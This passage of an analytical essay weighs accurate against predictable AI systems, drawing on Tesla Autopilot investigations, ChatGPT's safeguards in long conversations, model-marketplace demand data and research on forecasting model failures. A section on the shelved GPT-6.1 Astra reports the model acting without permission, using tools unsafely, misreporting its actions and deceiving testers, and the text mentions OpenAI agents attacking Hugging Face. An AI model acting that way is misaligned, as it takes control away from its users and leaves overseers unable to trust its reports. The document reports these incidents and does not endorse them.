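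Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the remedy in 98.8% of them by the end of 2025. But in April 2024 the agency had opened a second inquiry, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the remedy, none with reported injuries, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

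The investigation can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than its rivals or than ordinary driving. Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, so NHTSA was uncertain of the true crash rate and relied partly on judging the circumstances of each crash. It also didn't compare Autopilot with a more accurate system whose failures came at random. The case is still strong evidence that a warning in a manual and a human fallback weren't enough to prevent deaths, even when the hazard was in plain view. The two-car comparison in *PredictaBoard* assumes that a driver who knows about a weakness will be ready for it.

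Warnings can also come too late to use. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and has software that should detect when glare or dust has impaired them. That software is a kind of success predictor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA was still investigating in July 2026, when it asked Tesla for more information about whether drivers get enough time to respond.

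### ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI disclosed a predictable weakness in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that the chatbot's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

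OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. The warning identified a type of conversation in which failure was more likely, but nobody could use it to predict which conversations would go wrong. It was also of little use to the people most at risk, since someone in a crisis is unlikely to check a company's website to see how reliable its safeguards are, so any referral had to come from OpenAI.

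OpenAI's remedies included bringing in another model, a parent or a friend as a fallback. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it reported that parents were receiving safety notifications about their teenagers' use and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify.

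OpenAI also worked on reducing the failure itself, though the results below are all self-reported. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that by October the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the remaining errors don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. In May 2026 the company announced further training and a system of short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% on internal tests. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so the figure can't show how much risk remains.

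The same documents show why referral is hard when few users need it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million people at the 900 million weekly users it reported four months later. If a detector found 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 users correctly and about 9,985 by mistake out of every million. Only about one flagged user in eight would be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

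Several families blame ChatGPT for deaths. In early 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the request for coordination discussed eight of them, and five of those included wrongful death claims. Two of the people who died were 16 and 17. These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. OpenAI's admission about long conversations doesn't establish that this weakness caused any particular death.

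Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports a similar suit and OpenAI's response that it has worked with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards. Oregon sued in November, seeking at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

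### Who bears the harm

Total harm can fall while some people become worse off. Failures are often predictable because they share a feature, and that feature may belong to a group of people. Suppose the 200 flagged tasks in the example all come from speakers with an accent that a voice system handles badly, and these speakers have to wait a long time for a human operator when they are referred.

With the accurate system, whose failures fall evenly on everyone, each task has a 10% chance of failure and an expected cost of 0.1*C*. With the predictable system, the expected cost is *r* for each flagged speaker and 0.02*C* for everyone else. The predictable system has the lower total cost as long as *r* is below 0.42*C*, but flagged speakers are worse off under it if *r* is above 0.1*C*. When *r* is between those two figures, a buyer who looks only at the total will choose the system that is worse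 for flagged speakers. If the operator paid for prompt human service, flagged speakers might get the best treatment of all, but if there is no human service, referral means they are turned away.

Referral can also widen accuracy gaps between groups on the tasks that the system keeps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Across five image and text datasets, abstention could raise average accuracy while widening these gaps. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining tasks fell as the classifier abstained more often.

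Letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can lower its accuracy on a group if it is often confidently wrong about that group. For example, one dataset contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them against a matching background. A classifier can learn to judge by the background, and it will then tend to misclassify waterbirds photographed on land. Suppose it gets 60 out of 100 such pictures right and 40 wrong, and is confident in 30 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones remain, so its accuracy on the pictures it still classifies is 50%, down from 60% on the full set.

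Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to train models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, trained models so that a given score, which is used to decide whether to abstain, would imply the same chance of each outcome whatever a person's group. They proved that abstention helps all groups under this condition. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, developed a method that also controls how often the classifier abstains in each group. These methods can spread the burden more evenly, but their designers have to know which groups to consider, and the methods can't provide a fallback for people whose tasks the system declines.

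### Attackers

The formula is based on the usual mix of tasks, but someone who wants the system to fail can choose the tasks. If an attacker can recognise the kind of task that the predictable system's predictor flags, and nobody withholds such tasks, each attempt has a 92% chance of causing a failure, compared with 10% against the accurate system. However, random failures protect only against attackers with few attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 of them against the accurate system for a 90% chance of at least one failure.

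Defenders can use the same failure forecasts as attackers to block or examine risky tasks, and they will often have better records. But attackers could overwhelm the people who handle referrals by deliberately submitting many tasks that will be flagged. Users need to know about a weakness to avoid it, but publishing the details makes it easier to exploit. A developer may be able to give users general advice and share the details only with those who can repair the system.

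### What foresight allows

Proponents can reply that an unforeseen failure of equal severity is worse. If two systems fail equally often and equally badly, having a forecast can't increase the least harm a user can achieve, because the user can always ignore it. Attackers and careless supervisors are exceptions, since a forecast may change their behaviour. Otherwise the reply is correct, but it applies only to systems of equal accuracy. A less accurate system fails more often, so its forecasts have to prevent enough harm to make up for the extra failures.

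A manufacturer that knows where its system fails can go beyond referring individual tasks and restrict the system's use or repair it. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely through car parks, and received reports of about 100 crashes. But Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case, having found mainly minor property damage at low speeds and no injuries. A system restricted to walking pace can fail fairly often without doing much harm.

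However, being able to fix known weaknesses weakens the case for accepting a less accurate system. A known weakness is easier to fix, as OpenAI tried to do with long conversations, but a successful fix makes the system more accurate. Predicting failures then helps improve accuracy and gives no reason to sacrifice it. People also remain exposed to the weakness until it is fixed, and OpenAI was still working on its safeguards for long conversations nearly nine months after disclosing the problem.

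Insurance is a weaker argument for predictability than it may seem. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know the likely total cost of failures, so a system that fails at random on a steady 10% of tasks can be easy to insure. Forecasts for individual tasks do let an insurer charge more for risky uses, such as driving at night, which gives owners a reason to avoid them. But insurance itself spreads the cost of an injury and doesn't prevent it.

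Foreseeability matters more for liability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that unforeseeable failures make it hard to hold anyone responsible. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases present chatbots as consumer products whose design and warnings create foreseeable risks. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has defended itself by arguing that it repeatedly told drivers FSD can't drive the car by itself. NHTSA's position on Autopilot suggests that such warnings may not be enough if the manufacturer could foresee that drivers would stop paying attention.

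People harmed by a foreseeable risk aren't guaranteed compensation. Mondaq notes that defendants can still dispute whether they owed a duty, whether the law recognises the injury and whether the product caused it. Courts haven't settled whether product liability law covers chatbots. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", and a court that accepted this description might reject the product liability claims.

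Unless the law penalises ignorance, liability may also discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, because their published findings can become evidence against them. The state complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe, for example, cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

These replies refute the broadest version of the objection, that predictability is worthless because predictable failures can be severe. People can use foresight to restrict a system, repair it and hold its maker responsible. The argument about severe residual failures remains open, because neither the Tesla nor the OpenAI evidence includes a comparison between the failures a predictor missed and those of a more accurate system. The objection still holds for tasks that nobody can withhold from the system or take over in time, because a forecast doesn't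 compensate for lower accuracy on those tasks. A buyer considering a less accurate but more predictable system should therefore test both the predictor and the fallback under realistic conditions, with the people who will do the work.

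## The objection that buyers will choose the most capable system anyway

Critics reply that few buyers will make the cost comparison that shows when a less accurate but more predictable system is worth having. They expect people to buy whichever system does best in demonstrations and on leaderboards, which are public rankings by test score. If so, a developer that gave up capability to make its system's failures more predictable would lose customers to rivals that hadn't.

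### Why the market might favour capability

A seller can easily show capability by having a system write a working program in a minute, which can impress an audience without any statistics. Showing predictability takes longer, because somebody has to run many tasks, record the failures and try to forecast them. If a buyer tries the two example systems on 50 tasks each, she will see about five failures from the accurate system and ten from the predictable one. The predictable system will look worse unless she finds a pattern in its failures, and ten may be too few to reveal one. The seller can't easily settle the matter by publishing a predictability score, because predictability depends on the predictor and the mix of tasks, both of which may be different for the buyer.

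Public rankings give buyers little help in comparing how predictably systems fail. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The version it used combines eight tests of skills such as scientific reasoning, programming and following instructions. None of them measures whether people can predict a model's failures.

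Standard tests can miss even a rise in the failure rate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to reply more warmly and tested them on factual and medical questions. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. On two popular tests of knowledge and mathematics, only one of the five models did noticeably worse than before, and on only one of the tests. The experiment didn't measure how predictable the failures were, and their link with sadness could help someone predict them. But buyers who rely on standard tests can miss a change in predictability as well as a rise in failures.

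Even a well-informed buyer may not pay the full cost of a failure. If a bank's system wrongly rejects a loan application, the applicant bears much of the loss, whereas the bank pays the whole bill when an employee reviews a referred case. Let *s* be the share of each failure's cost that falls on the buyer. For the 1,000 tasks in the example, the accurate system costs the buyer 100*sC* and the predictable one costs 16*sC* + 200*r*. The predictable system is cheaper for the buyer when

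*r* < 0.42*sC*.

If each referral costs 0.1*C*, the predictable system is worth buying only if the buyer bears at least 24% of the cost of failures. A buyer who bears 20% pays 20*C* with the accurate system and 23.2*C* with the predictable one. She will choose the accurate system, even though the total cost to everyone is 100*C* instead of 36*C*.

Buyers who can't see the gain in predictability won't pay for it, and buyers who bear little of the harm don't much want it. All developers might be content to give up some capability together, but none of them gains by going first. How quickly the first one would lose customers depends on how easily people can switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users of chat assistants, who were probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. Of these, 82.4% used at least two models and 52.9% three or more. People who already use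 a rival's assistant can leave easily, though they could just as easily move to a more predictable assistant if they noticed the difference and cared about it.

### From forecast to recommendation

Even if buyers won't choose a predictable system, it doesn't follow that nobody should recommend one. Many drivers speed when they think they won't be caught, but that is no argument against speed limits. If the predictable system would do less harm overall, poor sales are a reason to find out what is putting buyers off. Buyers may lack information, or the harm may fall on other people, and governments know how to reduce both problems. A hospital that has worked out its own costs can also buy the predictable system whatever other hospitals do, as long as somebody sells it.

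The forecast that buyers will choose the most capable system affects whom to advise. If a careful developer makes its product less capable and its customers move to a less predictable rival, unpredictable systems may end up handling more tasks than before. Anyone who accepts the forecast should therefore direct the recommendation at regulators, insurers and large purchasers, who can change the terms for many developers at once. The forecast is also not an objection to the milder demand from Rabanser and colleagues that developers report reliability alongside accuracy. Publishing a reliability figure doesn't make a system less capable, and it would give buyers some of the information they lack.

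### What buyers have chosen

The most detailed public data on demand come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets app developers send requests to hundreds of language models through one connection, which makes switching easy. Researchers measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

New models attract users quickly. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three releases in early 2025 and found that demand for each jumped and then settled within a few weeks. Demirer and colleagues, whose study replaces Fradkin's preliminary one and adds data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, found that none of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on the market in February. Those ten models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new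 model rose.

Most buyers weren't using the most capable model available. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, while about 90% of tokens went through models scoring 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used also varied by task, from 0.51 for programming to 0.32 for translation. Among programmers, the lead in usage passed from one Claude model to the next until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as a fast and cheap alternative.

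Price also had a large effect. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models, whose developers control who can run them, handled roughly 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost $0.23 per million and achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance. Demirer and colleagues put the closed share at 60% to 75% for most of 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still growing. The earlier and later shares cover different groups of closed models, so the real decline may be smaller than it looks. Still, it suggests that many buyers will accept a somewhat weaker model to save money.

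Buyers also sometimes pay more for a model with lower scores. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost $3 per million tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and, without its reasoning mode, scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark against Gemini's 72.9%. He suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with programming tools, or qualities the benchmarks didn't measure. Predictable failures could be one of those qualities, but the data don't isolate their effect. The comparison is also early, since the data end about two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared, and Google limited how much developers could use the first version.

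Buyers in these studies give up capability for price and speed, which refutes the literal claim that they always take the most capable system. The studies couldn't detect whether buyers would also give up capability for predictability. Demirer and colleagues estimated how daily use depends on price, speed, response delay and the length of text a model accepts, and found that a 1% higher price went with about 1.1% fewer tokens. But their preferred estimate compares different companies serving the same open model on the same day, so it excludes any difference in predictability between models.

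There is some evidence in the Azure data that few firms act on forecasts of failure. A firm that knew which tasks its usual model would fail could send them to another model, but more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Fradkin found that two programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, spread their work more widely across models, though he couldn't see how their users decided which model got which task.

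### What users notice

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers, people paid for small online jobs, what it means to feel that you can predict an AI system. Some linked slight unpredictability with a better or more powerful system. One praised racing games in which you can't tell whether your opponent is human, and questioned the point of an AI that is too predictable. Another expected AI to become slightly unpredictable once it had a mind of its own.

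If many buyers feel this way, a developer that advertised predictability might put them off. But these comments come from a few people, none of whom had to choose between two systems, and they concern predictable output rather than predictable failure. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Willison (2024), describe the opposite attitude, observing that people expect AI in consumer products to behave like software and therefore give the same result each time.

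Schuff and colleagues also ran an experiment with a more awkward result for proponents of predictability. They showed 200 people 20 outputs from a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new reviews. For 50 of them, the researchers added random noise to the program. These people made significantly worse predictions but didn't rate the program as less predictable or trust it less. Across all participants, the correlation between rated predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05, although a more flexible statistical analysis found a modest link.

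The format of the program's explanations also affected the ratings. People who saw the important words highlighted rated the program as more predictable than people who saw the same information in a bar chart, but they predicted its labels no better. A seller might make a system feel more predictable just by changing the display. Participants predicted the program's labels whether or not those labels were correct, so the experiment didn't measure how well people can tell where a system will fail. But it suggests that buyers shouldn't trust their impression from a short trial.

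### Buyers and sellers who accept limits

Some developers have given up functions to make their systems more predictable. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five firms developing AI, and all six worried about unpredictable behaviour. The development lead at a small healthcare software company said the company had cut functions for this reason and could so far explain every faulty result. A designer at a large consulting company reported using the company's system only in confined spaces.

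The healthcare company made the trade that critics say the market won't allow, but strict regulation bound both it and its competitors. The interviews are few and predate today's chatbots, and explaining a failure afterwards is easier than foreseeing it. The interviewees tended to think that staying safe was ultimately up to the user, a view that leaves other people to bear the consequences of failures.

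Firms can also pin a model version, which means they keep using it after a better one comes out. This could be a way to get predictability, because a firm that has used a model for a year knows something about where it fails, and a new version may fail in different places. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that developers were still sending requests to older open models such as Qwen2.5-72B despite later releases in the same family, but it cautions that a snapshot of use doesn't prove inertia. Demirer and colleagues also found substantial demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet had appeared. Neither study shows why. Some firms may prefer the old model because they know how it fails, while others may not have tested the new one yet.

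The effect of insurance depends on the terms. Some business liability policies now exclude losses caused by AI. These exclusions apply to foreseeable and random failures alike, but they leave the buyer with a larger share of the cost, which can make the predictable system the better choice, as the earlier calculation shows. Full cover at a flat premium has the opposite effect, because the buyer pays the same however many failures occur. If the premium depends on past claims, the predictable system has an advantage as long as its owner acts on the forecasts. In the example, the insurer would see 16 harmful failures per 1,000 tasks instead of 100.

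Purchasing rules need the same care. A public body that requires 85% accuracy would admit the accurate system and exclude the predictable one. Requiring a system to handle at least 70% of tasks, with errors on no more than 5% of them, would admit the predictable system and exclude the accurate one. Only the second rule rewards predictable failures, because it counts the errors that remain after referral. Regulators can also make sellers disclose more. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. That should help buyers, though a list of circumstances isn't a tested forecast of when the system will fail.

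Driverless taxis are the best commercial example of a system with predictable limits. Companies such as Waymo run cars without a driver only in set areas and conditions. The company declines trips outside those limits, and the customer finds another way to travel. The operator therefore enforces referral before the task begins, whereas Tesla left Autopilot's drivers to judge when the system couldn't handle the conditions. Passengers evidently accept a service that can't take them everywhere. But these companies also need crashes to be very rare within the limits, and they have a strong incentive to widen the limits as the cars improve. Their success shows that a narrow system can sell, but not that customers would accept one that fails more often on the trips it does take.

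### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor.

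Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything involving safety and alignment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes it as a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. The new model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a hard task is finished. But an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through ones people put there on purpose.

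The decision counts against the idea that competition always forces a developer to release its most capable system, but it gives little evidence about buyers, who never got the chance to choose. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. It was under scrutiny for earlier incidents, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and it could still offer its previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also did not clearly choose predictable failures over fewer failures. It objected that the model overstepped its authority too often, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI would have released the model if it could have predicted when this would happen. The model's inaccurate accounts of its actions are more relevant to predictability. If an agent misreports what it did, its user loses a warning that something has gone wrong, and any reactive forecast based on the agent's account becomes less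 reliable.

### Assistants and systems that act alone

When a person checks every answer, it often makes sense to prefer the more accurate system. Suppose the checker catches every failure and redoes the task at a cost of 0.1*C*, the same as a referral. If each check costs 0.01*C*, the accurate system costs 20*C* per 1,000 tasks, with 10*C* for checking and 10*C* for redoing the 100 failures. The cheapest policy with the predictable system is to refer the flagged tasks and check the rest, which costs 29.6*C*. The accurate system remains cheaper until a check costs about 0.026*C*, roughly a quarter of the cost of doing the task by hand. If a check costs 0.05*C*, the accurate system costs 60*C* and the predictable one 36*C*, because the user can refer the flagged tasks and leave the rest unchecked.

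A programmer who can test code in seconds has good reason to want the more accurate model. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent OpenRouter use in the data from Demirer and colleagues, which leave out people who use chatbots through the AI developers' own apps. Rapid upgrading on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence that buyers neglect predictability in the settings where it would help them most.

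When a system acts alone, the comparison is again 100*C* against 36*C*. The buyer then gains more from predictability, but only if she bears enough of the harm. A taxi company can expect to pay when its car injures someone, but a person whose agent sends misleading messages to a thousand strangers may pay nothing. The market objection is therefore most serious for systems that act alone and mainly harm outsiders. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work with little human involvement, so it was one of the systems for which customers' preferences protect the public least.

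### A test of the objection

Nobody in these studies had to choose between systems while seeing their predictability scores. An experiment could offer buyers the accurate system and the predictable one, and deduct the cost of failures and referrals from a budget given to each buyer. Half of the buyers would see only each system's accuracy. The other half would also see the share of tasks each system can handle without referral while making errors on at most 5% of them, which is 0% for the accurate system and 80% for the predictable one.

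If the extra figure led many more people to choose the predictable system, the main obstacle would be a lack of information, which better leaderboards could do much to fix. If people kept choosing the accurate system even when it cost them more, the critics would be right about buyers' preferences. The experimenter could also vary how much of each failure's cost the buyer pays. If buyers switched to the predictable system only when they paid most of the cost, they would be responding to incentives, and stricter liability would influence their choices more than a new score. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could try a version of this with real customers by adding a predictability score to some of its model pages, next to the existing prices and uptime figures.

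## The objection that better forecasts make a weaker model unnecessary

Any predictability score on a marketplace page would depend on the predictor as well as the system, which leads to a third objection. If the most accurate system seems to fail at random, people can keep it and look for a better predictor, so nobody has to settle for a weaker system.

Proponents make much of this argument themselves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the choice as one between pairs of systems and predictors. Pacchiardi and colleagues list three ways to enlarge the predictably valid region: building better assessors, building more predictable models, or developing the two together. They also note that seemingly random errors may follow a pattern nobody has found yet.

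### The accurate system with a better predictor

In the running example, the accurate system fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and nobody can foresee which. Suppose researchers find a pattern in the failures and build a predictor that flags 100 tasks, 84 of them failures. The user refers those 100 and leaves the other 900 to the system, which fails on 16. The total cost is 16*C* + 100*r*, compared with 16*C* + 200*r* for the predictable system. Both systems leave 16 failures, but the accurate one needs half as many referrals, so its total cost is lower for any positive *r*.

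The new predictor has an AUROC of 0.91, which is lower than the predictable system's 0.95. The accurate system can win with a worse predictor because it has fewer failures to catch. To see how much worse, suppose a referral costs 0.1*C* and the predictor flags a share *h* of the failures and, by mistake, a share *w* of the successes. The cost is then

100(1 − *h*)*C* + 0.1(100*h* + 900*w*)*C* = 100*C* − 90(*h* − *w*)*C*.

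When a predictor only sorts tasks into two groups, its AUROC, *A*, is ½ + (*h* − *w*)/2, so the cost equals (190 − 180*A*)*C*. The accurate system matches the predictable one's cost of 36*C* when *A* reaches about 0.86. At the same AUROC, calibrated predictors with more finely graded forecasts usually give a higher cost and never a lower one, so the accurate system needs an AUROC of at least about 0.86 to match the predictable one.

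### Two early tests

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes an assessor that avoided nearly half of GPT-3's failures at reformatting messy data. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the size of the GPT-3 model, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and simple facts about the text, such as whether an item contained digits.

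The assessor reached an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135. GPT-3's own probabilities did slightly better, at 0.929 and 0.110, but they are available only after the model has run.

Performance on this task was unusually easy to forecast. In an earlier evaluation, the largest GPT-3 got 56% of items right with one worked example in the prompt and almost 90% with ten, so the number of examples was already a strong clue to its accuracy.

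Pacchiardi and colleagues had much less success with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam of 11,383 questions. Few of their 492 model-assessor pairs beat guessing by much. Even with a predictor as good as their best, which had an AUROC near 0.7, the accurate system in the example would have a cost of at least 64*C*.

The predictably valid region was also small. The leading pairs did well when the user accepted errors on 20% of the questions kept, but the best model was already right on 75% of all questions. The region shrank drastically at a tolerance of 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. Results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems that the assessors hadn't trained on, and different pairs performed best there.

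The best pairs on MMLU-Pro all contained models from the top quarter for accuracy, which supports the objection. A user choosing from this list had no reason to pick a weak model for its predictability. But when assessors are this poor, accuracy mostly determines the ranking, so the result doesn't show what would happen with good assessors.

### Rating what a task demands

Describing tasks better can improve forecasts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics, and a 19th number is for how hard the answer is to guess. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts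 the success of AI*.

The same scales can describe a model. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4.

To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a separate random forest on the 19 ratings for each of 15 language models. They used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and compared the results with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One was a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

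| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted success best on unfamiliar material, where the word embeddings did worse than guessing. Forecasts based on the ratings were also well calibrated. On average, the predicted chances of success differed from the observed rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

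Some of this success may not carry over to ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues got fairly good forecasts from three ratings: how unusual a question is, how much work it bundles together and how hard the answer is to guess. The third rating may help less with office tasks, because few of them come with a list of options that gives any model a chance of being right. The questions also range from very easy to very hard, which makes successes and failures easier to tell apart than they would be among tasks of similar difficulty. However, the researchers point out that mistakes in the grading and the ratings lower the forecasts' measured scores.

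The study also allows a rough test of the objection on real models. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 71%, but GPT-4o's failures were slightly easier to forecast (AUROC 0.88 versus 0.85). The test assumes that the forecasts for successes and failures form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the user chooses the best cut-off. If a referral costs 0.1*C*, o1 costs about 64*C* per 1,000 tasks and GPT-4o about 76*C*. Under these assumptions, the more accurate model costs less even though its failures are harder to predict.

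On new benchmarks, the AUROC falls to 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. If their accuracy stays the same, the two models cost nearly the same, about 88*C* for o1 and 86*C* for GPT-4o. Giving every task to a person costs only slightly more, at 100*C*. When a referral costs 0.3*C*, o1 again costs much less than GPT-4o, at 148*C* against 191*C*. In this comparison, the less accurate model does about as well as o1 only when the tasks are unfamiliar and referrals are cheap.

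### Looking inside the model

People with access to a model's internal activations can use them to forecast failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained linear probes on trivia questions for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other kinds of knowledge questions, and they beat both the models' stated confidence and predictors with no access to the activations. They did worse on mathematics, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 for them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

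In an example from the same paper, a better predictor recovered most of the predictability that a model seemed to have lost. The paper tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics at different levels of reasoning effort, taking the most common of five answers each time. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network that used the same activations scored 0.79 at low effort and 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still contained the information, but in a form that the linear probe couldn't extract.

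This didn't work everywhere. The neural network was worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts at competition problems, and the gap was widest at high effort.

Waiting until the model has begun to reason can also help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its text through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe on the model's internal state predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be correct, counting only cases where the model hadn't yet stated an answer. This figure is imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. But a forecast at that stage would let a user stop a run that was likely to fail, possibly before an agent had taken any action.

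### Asking the model

A simpler method is to ask the system how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting this, except in the Claude family, where they seemed to improve.

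In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in turn. It earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and saw the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline roughly half the offers, and its profits rose even though it had become no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Correcting overconfidence can therefore be valuable on its own.

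In the third experiment, models worked on longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. Only four of the ten models forecast significantly better after finishing a task than after the first step, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models to rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185. The ratings did pick out the hardest problems, as the models answered 38% correctly in the quarter they had rated hardest, compared with about 67% in each of the two quarters they had rated easiest. Outside the hardest quarter, the ratings were of little use for deciding which problems to refer.

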